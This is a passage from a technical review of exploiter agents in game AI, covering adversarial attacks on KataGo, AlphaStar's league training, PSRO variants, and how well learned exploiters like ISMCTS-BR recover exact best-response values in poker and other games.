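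The repairs had some effect. Against the original KataGo with 4,096 visits, the cyclic exploiter had won 97% of games, while no retrained exploiter in the table won more than 75% at that search budget. Both the gift attack and the separately trained attack on the nine-round KataGo weakened as KataGo searched more. As with Solly, the lower figures may mean that KataGo became less exploitable, or only that its remaining weaknesses were harder for this method to find. The nine rounds of training also made KataGo weaker at ordinary play, and it lost 66% of its games to the network it had started from when both used 4,096 visits.

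The transformer's losses rule out convolutional networks as the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely remaining explanation. A program that only plays copies of itself may never have a reason to build or attack a large ring, so no opponent exploits its mistakes about rings. The researchers leave open whether a much deeper transformer or another design would do better.

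### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has changed considerably since the May 2024 network. Its developers announced a strong new network on their training site in March 2026 and a larger one in April, which then began to generate self-play games. By August 2026 they had also released networks based on transformers, according to *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, a company that sells computer analysis of Go games. AI Sensei says these networks misread complicated fights less often.

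These reports describe better ordinary play. The ratings on the training site come from about two million games, all between KataGo networks, and the developers warn that this may inflate them slightly. The developers include a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but networks with similar training are likely to share a blind spot, and none plays to exploit it. Two networks could therefore have the same rating even if only one could handle ring-shaped groups.

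The 2026 networks may do better than the transformer of Tseng and colleagues, because KataGo's training had included cyclic positions since 2022 and the transformer's included none. But the May 2024 network had the same kind of training and still lost most of its games to a new exploiter. Tseng and colleagues also cite *ResTNet* (2024), which found that a hybrid of a transformer and a convolutional network was more robust than a convolutional network of similar size but still misjudged some cyclic positions. The 2024 win rates can't be carried over to the 2026 networks, and running the 2024 exploiters against them would mostly test whether KataGo is still vulnerable to the particular rings those exploiters build. A useful estimate requires an exploiter trained against the new networks.

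## Exploiter agents in league training

Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo after it had been trained, so its developers could repair a weakness only after an attack exposed it. *League training* makes such attacks part of the training itself. A group of agents learns together, and some of them, called exploiters, train only to find weaknesses in the others. The best-known league produced AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a war game in which two players gather resources, build armies and see only part of the map.

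### What self-play forgets

In plain self-play, an agent practises only against the strategies it currently uses, so it may forget how to beat those it has dropped. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) illustrates this with three StarCraft units that counter one another like rock, paper and scissors. A learning agent favours the units that are easier to learn. It plays the others badly, so they seem weak and it abandons them, even though an opponent who plays them well could still beat it.

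*Fictitious self-play* draws opponents equally from all the agent's past versions. This reduces forgetting, but the agent spends many games on opponents it already beats almost every time. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues compared the two methods on one map and one match-up. They rated each agent against a fixed set of test opponents and recorded its lowest win rate against any of its own past versions, averaged over training.

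Self-play reached an Elo rating of 1519 but scored only 46% on the second measure. Fictitious self-play scored about 70%, but its rating was 1143. An even mix of self-play and a modified form of fictitious self-play did well on both, with a rating of 1540 and a score of about 70%. Self-play's rating was only 21 points below the mix's, so the ratings alone would not have revealed its forgetting.

*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) also found that plain self-play did well against fixed opponents. In this card game, a PPO agent trained against its current self won 43.5% of games against the hardest of three fixed opponents, while one trained against its saved checkpoints won 40.6%. The paper notes that the checkpoints might improve robustness in longer training. Win rates against fixed opponents can't show which agent would lose more to an exploiter.

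### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind first trained a network to imitate human players, using 971,000 recorded games. This network outranked 84% of human players, and every agent in the league started from it. StarCraft players choose one of three races, each with its own units and buildings. For each race, DeepMind trained one *main agent*, one *main exploiter* and two *league exploiters*, making twelve learning agents in all. The system regularly saved frozen copies of these agents as permanent opponents, and after 44 days the league had almost 900 players.

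| | Main agent | Main exploiter | League exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | 35% current main agents; 50% all frozen players; 15% past main exploiters and old main agents it can no longer beat | Current main agents, but half its games are against their older copies while it wins less than 20% | All frozen players |
| When the system freezes a copy | Every 2 billion steps | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | When it beats every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
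| Reset to the imitation network | Never | After every copy | After a copy, with probability 25% |

League training is meant to produce the main agents, which have to beat all opponents. A main exploiter only has to beat the current main agents, so its strategy can lose to most other players. League exploiters look for strategies that beat every player in the league. Resetting the exploiters encourages new ones to find different attacks.

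The league chooses frozen opponents by *prioritised fictitious self-play*. Agent $A$ meets player $B$ with probability

$$\frac{f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } B])}{\sum_C f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } C])}.$$

The usual weighting is $f(x) = (1-x)^p$, which favours the hardest opponents. Suppose a main agent beats 99 players 95% of the time and one new exploiter only 10% of the time. If it drew opponents with equal probability, the exploiter would get 1% of the games, and learning to beat it 95% of the time too would raise the agent's average win rate by less than one percentage point. With $p = 2$, the exploiter gets $0.81/(99 \times 0.0025 + 0.81)$, or about 77% of the games.

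Main exploiters that are losing badly use $f(x) = x(1-x)$ instead, which favours opponents of similar strength. An older main agent that the exploiter beats half the time gets about five times the weight of one that it beats 5% of the time. The resulting curriculum is much like those used against Go programs.

Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft* describes a tactic that AlphaStar may have learned from the exploiters. Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional player who worked with the team, showed the reporter a match in which AlphaStar used a single unit to plug a gap in a defensive wall of buildings. When the reporter asked whether this came from the exploiters, Vinyals credited reinforcement learning in general and the exploiters in particular.

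### What the exploiters added

Vinyals and colleagues tested the exploiters' contribution with an ablation, which compares a system with and without some of its parts. They again used one map and one match-up.

| League | Main agent's Elo rating | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1824 | 62% |

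*Relative population performance* compares two leagues. Each league chooses the best mixture of its own players, and the score is the expected result when these mixtures play each other. A league scores well if its players can exploit the other league's players without being too exploitable themselves.

Both measures show a large benefit, but neither involved training a new exploiter against the finished main agent. Vinyals and colleagues call relative population performance a measure of exploitability, but it counts only attacks by players already in the leagues. Adding exploiters can also raise this score directly, since they give a league more players to choose from. The Elo test opponents included 20 league exploiters from AlphaStar's full training run, so a league with its own league exploiters had probably practised against similar play.

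AlphaStar then played people on Battle.net, the game's official online service. It reached Grandmaster level with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of active players. It played anonymously, and the final version played only 30 games per race, so opponents had little chance to study it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games don't directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be under repeated play. Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a professional who had played an early version, told DeepMind that he could still spot some of the system's weaknesses.

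### Double oracle and the stopping problem

AlphaStar's league is related to a method with a mathematical guarantee. *Double oracle* starts with a small set of policies for each player and repeats these steps:

1. Treat each policy in the sets as a single move, and find an equilibrium of the resulting small game. This gives each player a mixture of policies.
2. Find a best response to each player's mixture in the full game.
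3. Add the best responses to the sets. Stop if neither of them gains anything.

If exact best responses gain nothing against the mixtures, the mixtures form an equilibrium of the full game. A finite game has only finitely many policies to add, so the loop must eventually reach this point. Lanctot and colleagues' algorithm, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), replaces the exact best responses with learned ones. A league also adds learned responses, but as *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) explains, its main agent tries to beat every player, not just a mixture of some of them.

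Learned responses make the stopping rule less reliable. Suppose both players' sets in rock-paper-scissors contain only rock and paper. Paper beats rock, so in the equilibrium of this smaller game both players play paper. Scissors would win every time, but if the learner fails to find it and returns paper, it gains nothing and the loop stops. The estimated NashConv is then 0, while the true value is 2, the highest possible in this game.

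In a large game, a learner can easily miss the equivalent of scissors in rock-paper-scissors. An AlphaStar agent that has learned to fight with ground units does worse at first if it builds aircraft, because it uses them badly. It is very unlikely to find a successful air strategy by chance, since this takes thousands of correct steps. Stopping PSRO safely would therefore require an upper bound on NashConv, but a learned exploiter provides only a lower bound.

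Exploitability can also rise before the loop finishes, even with exact best responses. McAleer, Lanier and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Optimal Policy Population Growth in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, give an example with three strategies. The following payoffs to the row player reproduce it:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Both players start with only A, which loses 1 to B, so exploitability is 1. The loop then adds B. With only A and B available, both players always choose B, which loses 2 to C, so exploitability rises to 2. Another round would add C, which never loses, and bring exploitability down to 0. But researchers usually have to stop PSRO early in large games, and they may stop just after exploitability has risen.

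*Anytime double oracle*, the remedy that McAleer and colleagues propose, chooses the mixture differently. Each player may use only the policies in their own set, but the opponent may use any strategy in the full game:

$$\max_{\pi_i \in \Pi_i} \min_{\pi_{-i}} u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}).$$

Here $\Pi_i$ contains all mixtures of player $i$'s policies so far. With A and B available, the best mixture plays A two-thirds of the time and B one-third. Both B and C then win 2/3 against it, so exploitability falls from 1 to 2/3. Exploitability never rises from one round to the next, because the previous mixture remains available as the sets grow.

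Anytime PSRO, the version for large games, trains an exploiter continuously while the mixture adjusts to it. If the exploiter were always an exact best response and each round came within $\varepsilon$ of the best mixture, exploitability could rise by at most $2\varepsilon$ between rounds. This guarantee does not hold for a learned exploiter. In the example, if the exploiter never found C, B would look safe and the mixture would shift entirely to B, as in ordinary double oracle. In McAleer and colleagues' experiments, exploitability tended to rise less with anytime PSRO than with PSRO.

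Some equilibria mix a very large number of strategies, and if each round adds only a deterministic policy, the loop may have to collect them all. *Self-Play PSRO*, from the same paper, also adds a randomised policy in each round, and it often needed only a few rounds.

These methods don't necessarily beat self-play. Rudolph and colleagues measured the exact exploitability of seven algorithms in five mid-sized games, over 7,000 training runs. PSRO mostly did much worse than self-play with PPO and two similar algorithms, although some of its runs found an equilibrium in 3×3 Dark Hex. The researchers had tuned the self-play algorithms and used settings that encourage random play, which helps prevent cycling. They tested only the original PSRO, for 10 million steps per run, so a newer version or longer training might have changed the ranking.

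### Later leagues and cheaper exploiters

AlphaStar's league required more computing power than most research groups have. *TStarBot-X* (2020) reports that, on the team's hardware, an exploiter would have needed more than ten days between resets to train for as many steps as AlphaStar's exploiters did. The team's smaller copy of the league kept improving, but the paper describes the resulting strategies as lacking variety and strength. The researchers therefore designed new types of exploiter, including one that keeps supplying the main agent with opponents of similar strength.

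*A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* introduces ROA-Star, which gives each exploiter a goal. These exploiters are reportedly much better than AlphaStar's at finding weaknesses. ROA-Star's agents also learn to model their opponent during play. The final agent won more than half its games in repeated matches against top human players, a harder test than AlphaStar's anonymous games because the players could adapt.

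Exploiters can also learn faster by using the main agent's own judgement. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax Exploiter*, train a DQN exploiter with the reward

$$r'_t = r_t - \alpha\gamma \max_{a} Q(s_{t+1}, a),$$

where $Q$ is the frozen main agent's estimate of its own prospects at its next turn. The second term rewards moves after which the main agent expects to do badly, so the exploiter doesn't have to wait for the end of the game to learn whether a move helped. The weight $\alpha$ was only 0.01 in their largest test.

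This bonus has to be small because the opponent's estimates can be wrong. In Connect Four, against an opponent that looked only three moves ahead, an exploiter that relied entirely on the opponent's estimates lost most of its games. One that mixed a little of this signal with the actual game result learned faster than ordinary DQN. The bonus is a particular problem for exploits that the opponent misjudges. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stayed high until shortly before it lost its ring of stones, so the bonus would have discouraged the moves that built the cyclic attack.

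The largest test was a league for *For Honor*, a sword-fighting video game. An exploiter counted as converged once it won 85% of its duels against a frozen main agent, and each new exploiter started from scratch. In a run of over 100 hours, the league with the new reward produced 16 converged exploiters, and the league with the ordinary reward produced 13. The best main agent from the new-reward league won 80% of 1,000 duels against the best from the ordinary-reward league.

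Bairamian and colleagues conclude that the new league produced the more robust agent. Duels can't establish this, and nobody trained a fresh exploiter against either final agent. The sixteenth exploiter still reached 85% against a main agent that had already learned to beat the earlier exploiters, so the main agent still had weaknesses to exploit.

*Learning to Contest* (2026) gives more direct evidence that exploiters help during training. It studies a mainly cooperative game in which one agent may try to take more than its share, and it reports how much a best-responding agent could gain, so lower scores are better. An unprotected group scores 6. Agents trained against one fixed adversary scored 1.90 to 2.24, while those trained against a growing pool of learned exploiters scored 1.20 to 1.51. The game is not zero-sum, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to games such as StarCraft.

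Some recent leagues have no exploiters. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 75% of opponents are the learner's past checkpoints, and the rest come from 20 fixed policies. The fixed policies add variety, but none is trained to beat the current learner.

### Exploiters during and after training

AlphaStar's main exploiters won less often as training went on, and the main agents improved against 17 strategies held out for testing. Vinyals and colleagues reasonably take both trends as signs of growing robustness, but the exploiters' falling win rate doesn't show how exploitable the final agents were.

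One reason is that the main agents keep changing. Martin and Sandholm (2023), in *ApproxED*, point out that a small change in one player's strategy can completely change the best response, so the other player must learn again. Suppose an agent plays rock 36% of the time and the other two moves 32% each. An exploiter that always plays paper averages 0.04 per game. If the agent then moves four percentage points from rock to paper, the exploiter's average drops to zero until it learns to play scissors, even though the agent is exactly as exploitable as before. Martin and Sandholm suggest training a network that takes the agent's strategy as input and produces a response to it, or keeping several candidate responses ready.

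AlphaStar's main exploiters also had little time to train before being reset to the imitation network. The learning system processed about 50,000 steps a second, so they reached their limit of 4 billion steps in about 22 hours, or 2% of the main agents' training time. The strongest Go exploiter took far longer to succeed, and a reset halfway through would have erased its progress.

A high win rate during training is also hard to interpret, because the main agent may since have fixed the weakness. The win rate gives a lower bound on exploitability only for the versions that the exploiter played. As with the repaired Go programs, a good test of the final agent needs a new exploiter, trained against the frozen agent until it stops improving.

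Win rates inside a league can look very different from results against a newly trained exploiter. *FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024), which first published the Street Fighter II experiments from Ding's thesis, reports win rates inside the league at one stage of training. The left-side main agent was beating every right-side agent except the right-side main agent, so the exploiters on that side posed little threat to it. But the new PPO exploiter trained against the league's highest-rated left-side agent beat that agent almost every time. Li and colleagues recommend using the same exploiter algorithm and settings when comparing agents.

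*VGC-Bench* (2025) found a similar gap in competitive Pokémon, a team battle game. Its best agent, which first learned to imitate human players and then trained by fictitious play, won some games against a player who had qualified for the world championships. The researchers froze the top-rated agent in each of four versions of the task, which differed in the number of teams, and trained an exploiter against each. After 3 million steps, all four exploiters were winning almost every game. Strong human players also learned to beat the best agent after playing it enough times.

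## Checking learned exploiters against exact answers in small games

The exploiters in Pokémon and Street Fighter II won almost every game, so a better exploiter could have won little more. When an exploiter wins less than that, as Solly's did, its result doesn't show how much it missed. A researcher can find out if the game is small enough. They freeze an agent, compute exactly what a best response would earn against it, train an exploiter against the same agent, and work out what share of the exact value the exploiter recovers:

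$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{u_1(\rho_1, \pi_2) + u_2(\pi_1, \rho_2)}{\text{NashConv}(\pi)}.$$

The rock-heavy agent has a NashConv of 0.5 if it plays the same way in both seats. An exploiter that mixes 60% paper with 40% rock earns 0.15 in each seat, so it recovers 0.30 of the 0.5, or 60%. A share clearly above 100% means something is wrong with the test, such as the exploiter seeing hidden cards.

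### Results for ISMCTS-BR

*Approximate Exploitability* tests ISMCTS-BR, the exploiter that searches with the frozen agent's own policy, in several games with known exact values. These include Leduc poker, which has two rounds of betting and a deck of two jacks, two queens and two kings; Goofspiel, a card game of simultaneous bids; and Scotland Yard, a chase across a map. The table gives the share of the exact value that ISMCTS-BR recovered from each frozen agent.

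| Game | Random moves | Always fold | Always call | Call or raise at random | Always raise | CFR+, ten iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 98% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 99% | – |
| Limit hold'em | 90% | 100% | 97% | 94% | 89% | – |
| No-limit hold'em, four betting options | – | 100% | 99% | 95% | 77% | – |
| Goofspiel, 4 to 6 cards | 95–97% | – | – | – | – | 95.7–99.9% |
| Scotland Yard, four small maps | 96–99% | – | – | – | – | 94.9–99.9% |

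ISMCTS-BR also won at least 99% of the available reward from random players in Connect Four, Go and the full version of Scotland Yard. Nobody can compute the exact best-response value for the last two, so the paper assumes that a best response would always beat a random player.

In limit hold'em, ISMCTS-BR won about 90% of what a best response wins from a random player, but the missing tenth is a large amount because a random player loses so much. Over the two seats together, a best response wins 8,800 mbb/h and ISMCTS-BR won 7,960. The gap is 840 mbb/h in NashConv, or 420 in exploitability. That is about the total exploitability of Littlerock (422 mbb/h), the most exploitable of the seven competition programs that Johanson and colleagues measured. ISMCTS-BR might fall short by much less against a program like Littlerock, but its result against the random player can't show that.

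Local best response, the one-step poker exploiter, recovered only 65% of the possible winnings from the same random player. Against the program that always calls, it won 2,310 of a possible 2,330 mbb/h, slightly more than ISMCTS-BR's 2,270, because its check-or-call rule describes exactly how this opponent plays. An exploiter can therefore look more accurate than it is when the test agent happens to fit its assumptions.

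The lowest figure in the table, 77% against always-raise in no-limit hold'em, probably understates how well the exploiter did. The researchers did not have the exact value for this opponent, so they divided ISMCTS-BR's winnings, about 38.5 big blinds per hand, by 50, the value for always-call, which they argue is an upper bound. The true maximum is probably lower, because the exploiter can wait for free until all the cards are out against always-call but has to match a raise to see each new card against always-raise. If the maximum were 42, ISMCTS-BR's share would be 92%. In limit hold'em the exact value is known, so the 89% against always-raise is a real shortfall.

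These poker programs all ignore their cards, unlike any serious agent. CFR+ produces more realistic opponents. It goes through the game repeatedly. At each information state, it keeps a total for each move of how much more that move would have earned than its current play, resets negative totals to zero, and favours the moves with the highest totals. After ten iterations, its average policy still has weaknesses. ISMCTS-BR recovered at least 94.9% from these policies in all seven small games tested. This result is the paper's best evidence that the exploiter can find weaknesses that depend on the situation.

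### Different versions, different shares

The first version of *Approximate Exploitability*, from 2020, tested two forms of the exploiter against random play in Leduc poker. The form that stored a separate estimate for each information state in a table recovered 99.6% of the exact value, while the form that used a neural network recovered 85.9%. Both used the same search method, so the search probably did not cause most of the gap. The lower figure is more relevant to large games, where the exploiter has to use a network because a table would not fit in memory.

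The share the neural exploiter recovered also depended on the opponent. It recovered 93.3% against an agent trained with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, although that agent was about as exploitable as the random player (NashConv of 4.78 versus 4.74).

The shares recovered also changed considerably between the 2020 and 2022 versions of the paper. In limit hold'em, the share recovered from always-call rose from 69% to 97%, while the share recovered from the random player fell from 98.9% to 90%. An accuracy figure for ISMCTS-BR therefore applies only to one implementation with one set of settings. Of the settings varied in 2020, the number of search simulations per move had by far the largest effect, and the network design made little difference.

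In Leduc poker, calculating the exact value is millions of times faster than training an exploiter, so the only reason to train one there is to test it.

### Why a high share may not carry over

Percentages stop being useful as the frozen agent gets close to an equilibrium. Suppose luck or incomplete training throws off an exploiter's measured winnings by 0.02 chips per hand. If the agent's exploitability is 1 chip per hand, the error changes the percentage by two points. If it is 0.02, the same error can turn 100% into zero or 200%. *Approximate Exploitability* reports this problem for CFR+ policies with more than ten iterations. The exploiter's winnings stayed close to the exact value, but small differences caused large swings in the percentage. The absolute gap, in chips or points, is more informative for such agents.

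The final share also doesn't show how long the exploiter took to reach it. In the Leduc pair described earlier, CFR+ after seven iterations took longer to exploit than always-fold, although the two are almost equally exploitable. This is because the exploiter only has to learn to bet every hand against always-fold, while the right move against CFR+ depends on the cards and the betting so far. A short training run would probably give a higher share for always-fold, and testing only against always-fold would make the exploiter look ready for harder opponents too soon.

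Strong agents in large games have been harder for ISMCTS-BR to exploit than the small-game results would suggest. Against the reproduction of Slumbot, it won only about 71% as much as CDBR, the depth-limited search exploiter, so it recovered at most about 71% of the exact value, leaving aside the margins of error. In Go, it lost most of its games against AlphaZero agents until the researchers used a curriculum, which they could not have known was necessary from the small-game results.

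One reason for the difference is that weak agents make mistakes almost everywhere. An exploiter that plays at random for a while will find some of them and can improve from there. KataGo's weakness, by contrast, took more than a hundred moves to set up.

Small games also require a different kind of learning from large ones. Rudolph and colleagues object to testing training algorithms only on games like Leduc poker, because success there means learning very precise play at a few information states that recur often. In a large game, an agent has to play well at a vast number of information states it has never visited. The same objection applies to exploiters, because Leduc has only 936 information states and an exploiter can practise each of them many times.

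### Exact calculators for mid-sized games

Rudolph and colleagues have made much larger tests possible by releasing a software package, exp-a-spiel, that computes exact exploitability in five games with millions of information states.

| Game | States | Information states | First player's game value | Time to compute a best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice, two five-sided dice each | 236 million | 15.7 million | 0.018 | 11 s |
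| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 0.667 | 27 s |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 0.550 | 27 s |
| 3×3 Dark Hex | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 1.000 | 47 s |
| Abrupt 3×3 Dark Hex | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 0.384 | 47 s |

A player who tries to move onto a square that the opponent has secretly taken loses the turn in the abrupt versions and chooses again in the ordinary ones. The times come from a machine with a 24-core processor and 256 GB of memory. OpenSpiel's general-purpose calculator ran out of memory on that machine in all five games. Rudolph and colleagues say a full exploitability calculation takes less than two minutes on ordinary hardware.

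The package saves memory by describing a policy through a player's own sequences of moves instead of the whole game tree. Let $x$ list, for every sequence of moves that player 1 could make, the probability that player 1's policy would choose all of them when given the chance. Let $y$ do the same for player 2. Player 1's expected payoff is then

$$u_1(\pi_1, \pi_2) = x^\top A\, y,$$

where the matrix $A$ contains the payoffs, weighted by the probabilities of chance events. If player 2 is the frozen agent, $y$ is fixed, and the program first calculates $g = Ay$. This vector gives the payoff attached to each of player 1's sequences, already weighted by everything that chance and the frozen agent would do. The best response is the policy that maximises $x^\top g$, which the program finds by working backwards through player 1's information states.

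This form is roughly a thousand times more compact than the game tree. The matrix is still too large to store, so the program generates entries as it needs them. In the four games on a 3×3 board, it also processes the 9 × 9 = 81 possible sequences of the first two moves in parallel.

Rudolph and colleagues built the calculators to compare trained agents, which is how training papers typically use exploitability. *NashPG* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the exploitability of agents trained with its new method in Leduc poker, 3×3 Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe. For Battleship and no-limit hold'em, which are much larger, it compares average payoffs in head-to-head play. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) uses NashConv to evaluate agents that train partly on games simulated by a neural network.

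Researchers could use the same calculators to check a learned exploiter. Rudolph and colleagues came close when they tested their version of magnetic mirror descent, a self-play training algorithm. They report an approximate exploitability of about 0.14 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 in abrupt Dark Hex, compared with 0.15 and 0.20 in the algorithm's original paper. The agreement suggests that they reproduced the algorithm correctly. But they describe both pairs of figures as approximate, so the comparison doesn't show how far either pair falls below the exact values.

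### AlphaExploitem's exact ceilings

AlphaExploitem is a poker agent that reads the earlier hands of a session and adapts to its opponent's habits. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) test the agent against simple opponents in Leduc poker and in Kuhn poker, an even smaller game with three cards. For each opponent, they compute the *ceiling*, the average winnings of a best response, and report AlphaExploitem's results as a fraction of it.

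In Leduc poker, the ceilings range from 0.52 chips per hand for a very cautious player to 3.21 for one that mostly bets without a pair and mostly checks with a pair. The ceiling for a random player is 2.375. This agrees with an independent calculation in the 2020 version of *Approximate Exploitability*, which gives a NashConv of 4.74, or an exploitability of 2.37.

Murgoci and colleagues give the share for each opponent only in charts, but dividing their average winnings by the average ceilings gives an overall share. The equilibrium policy in the table is not designed to exploit any opponent.

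| Opponents | Average ceiling | Equilibrium policy | AlphaExploitem without the session history | AlphaExploitem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, seen in training | 0.41 | 0.08 (19%) | 0.09 (22%) | 0.38 (94%) |
| Kuhn, new | 0.20 | 0.04 (19%) | 0.03 (15%) | 0.10 (49%) |
| Leduc, seen in training | 1.53 | 0.41 (27%) | 0.54 (35%) | 1.10 (72%) |
| Leduc, new | 1.92 | 0.53 (28%) | 0.52 (27%) | 1.16 (60%) |

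These shares aren't comparable with those of ISMCTS-BR, which trains from scratch against each frozen agent. AlphaExploitem uses one set of weights for all opponents and must identify each one from play during the session. Some of its shortfall comes from playing the first hands before it has done so.

The equilibrium column shows why a share of the ceiling needs a baseline. The equilibrium policy knows nothing about its opponents, yet it wins about a quarter of the available chips in Leduc poker because they play badly. In the 2020 version of *Approximate Exploitability*, a near-equilibrium policy similarly won about 30% of what a best response would have won from the A2C agent. AlphaExploitem recovered 72% of the ceiling against the Leduc opponents it had trained with, but only 62% of the difference between the equilibrium policy's winnings and the ceiling.

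Averages can also hide uneven results. In Kuhn poker, the opponent that always folds has a ceiling of 1 chip per hand, over a third of the combined ceiling for the seven opponents seen in training. An exploiter could score well on average by beating this one player and learning little about the rest. Murgoci and colleagues point out that, with the new Kuhn opponents, the average instead hid improvement. AlphaExploitem's average winnings hardly seemed to rise during training, but it won a growing share of each opponent's ceiling, because it was improving against opponents from whom there was little to win. They excluded one near-equilibrium opponent from the share calculation because its ceiling was only about 0.001.

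One of the ceilings is not a true maximum. A new Kuhn opponent switches between a very aggressive style and always folding every 50 hands. The paper lists its ceiling as 0.333, which is what a best response would earn if the opponent chose between the two styles at random before every move. The ceilings for the separate styles are 0.25 and 1, so a player who knew which one was in use could average 0.625. AlphaExploitem receives the earlier hands as input and might detect the switch, so it could recover more than 100% of the listed value. If 0.625 replaces 0.333, the overall share it recovers against the new Kuhn opponents falls from 49% to 41%. As with PlayCache, the agent with a memory of its earlier choices, the usual calculation fails because the opponent's policy changes from game to game.

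### A calibration protocol

A researcher who plans to use an exploiter in a large game can first measure its accuracy as follows.

1. Choose two games with exact calculators. A very small one such as Leduc poker is good for finding bugs quickly. The second should be as large as possible and resemble the real target, for instance in how much information it hides.
2. Prepare frozen agents that cover a range of exploitability. The solvers in exp-a-spiel can supply some of them. After 512 iterations in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, fictitious play has an exploitability of 0.10, CFR (the algorithm that CFR+ improves on) 0.011, and CFR+ 0.0016. Add agents trained by the same method as the large-game agent, since they are likely to make similar mistakes.
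3. Plant a narrow weakness. Take a near-equilibrium policy, change its moves at a few information states, and recompute its exploitability. This tests whether the exploiter can find a rare mistake in otherwise good play.
4. Include an agent that nobody can beat. Rudolph and colleagues publish a strategy for 3×3 Dark Hex with which the first player always wins. An exploiter that wins even one game against it must be breaking the rules.
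5. Fix the exploiter's settings and training budget before looking at the exact answers, and keep some frozen agents back until the end. The developers of ISMCTS-BR found their tests against simple poker programs particularly helpful while they were building it, which is a sensible use of such tests. But an exploiter tuned on certain opponents will probably do better against them than against others.
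6. Train an exploiter for each seat, repeat the training several times, and measure the results. The exp-a-spiel package can also compute the exact payoff between two given policies, which removes the element of luck. This is practical for a DQN or PPO exploiter, whose network gives its policy directly. An exploiter that runs a search before every move would need millions of searches, so it is easier to play a large number of games.
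7. For each frozen agent, report the exact value, the exploiter's winnings, the absolute gap, the share, the winnings of an equilibrium policy and the training time. Give the worst result as well as the average. Check too whether the exploiter ranks the agents in the right order of exploitability, because comparisons between agents in a large game depend on that.
8. Use the same algorithm in the large game, and report its winnings there without scaling them up. If an exploiter recovered 95% in the small games and then won 1,000 mbb/h from a large poker program, dividing 1,000 by 0.95 would not give the program's exploitability. The lower bound is still 1,000, and the true figure could be several times higher.

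## Why exploiter training misses weaknesses

An exploiter that recovers nearly all of the exact best-response value in Leduc poker can still miss most of it in a large game. Some causes stop the exploiter from learning anything, while others leave it winning much less than it could. Different causes need different remedies, so it helps to know which one is responsible.

### No wins to learn from

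An exploiter that loses every game gets no signal about which of its moves are better. In ISMCTS-BR, the network then learns to predict a loss in every position, so every move the search tries has the same average result. The PUCB rule therefore spreads its simulations roughly in proportion to the probabilities the network already gives the moves. Training pushes those probabilities towards the search's choices, which already match them, so the network stops improving. PPO stalls in a similar way. It reinforces moves that turn out better than predicted, and no move does if the exploiter predicts a loss and always loses.

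The 2020 version of *Approximate Exploitability* reports a probable case of missed weaknesses in chess. The researchers trained an AlphaZero agent, saved copies during training and ran their exploiter against them. The exploiter beat a copy saved after 50,000 training steps but none saved after 100,000 steps or more, and three separate runs gave similar results. The researchers believe the exploiter never won a game against the later copies and so had nothing to learn from.

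The later copies were not strong chess players. With search, the agent could beat Stockfish, a leading chess program, at level 5 on a scale from 0 to 20, but not at higher levels. The paper's appendix gives a lower estimate of about level 0. Stockfish at full strength would almost certainly have beaten the agent nearly every time without any information about it. The failed runs are therefore no evidence that the agent was hard to exploit.

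The exploiter even drew about 10% of its games against a player that chose its chess moves at random. It probably needed more training in ordinary chess before it could look for subtle weaknesses.

One remedy is to begin with weaker opponents, as the later curriculum in Go did. The 2020 paper suggests another remedy, first training the exploiter's network on games that the frozen agent plays against itself. The exploiter would then start about as strong as the agent and win some games from the beginning.

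### Weaknesses behind long sequences

Suppose a frozen agent loses if its opponent plays ten particular moves in a row, and otherwise wins. The exploiter has five options at each move. Random play finds the sequence once in about 9.8 million ($5^{10}$) games on average. If the exploiter received feedback after each correct move, it could work out the moves one at a time. Each would take five random guesses on average, so the whole sequence would take about fifty guesses.

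An exploiter that has already learned to prefer other moves is much less likely than random play to make all ten moves in one game. If it picks at random only 5% of the time, it plays each of them with probability 0.01, so its chance of playing all ten is $0.01^{10}$, or 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>.

Real weaknesses can usually be exploited in more than one way. The cyclic attack on KataGo takes more than a hundred moves, but it works with rings of different sizes and in different places, so the exploiter didn't have to find one exact sequence. It could also learn from its side tasks while it was still losing.

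The obvious remedy is to add rewards for intermediate steps, such as damage inflicted in a fighting game. But the designer then needs some idea of what progress towards the weakness looks like. For example, a reward for capturing pieces would discourage an exploit that begins with a sacrifice. The Minimax Exploiter's bonus avoids this problem, except for exploits that the agent itself evaluates incorrectly.

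### Settling on a mild exploit

Even an exploiter that wins from the start can stop at the wrong exploit. Suppose that one opening move earns 0.1 per game whatever the exploiter does next. Another earns 0.9 if the exploiter follows it with the one correct move out of five, and loses 0.2 otherwise. While the exploiter is still choosing its second moves at random, the better opening averages

$$0.2 \times 0.9 - 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.02.$$

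The exploiter therefore learns to prefer the opening that earns 0.1. As it plays the other opening less often, it has fewer chances to find the follow-up that would make that opening worth 0.9.

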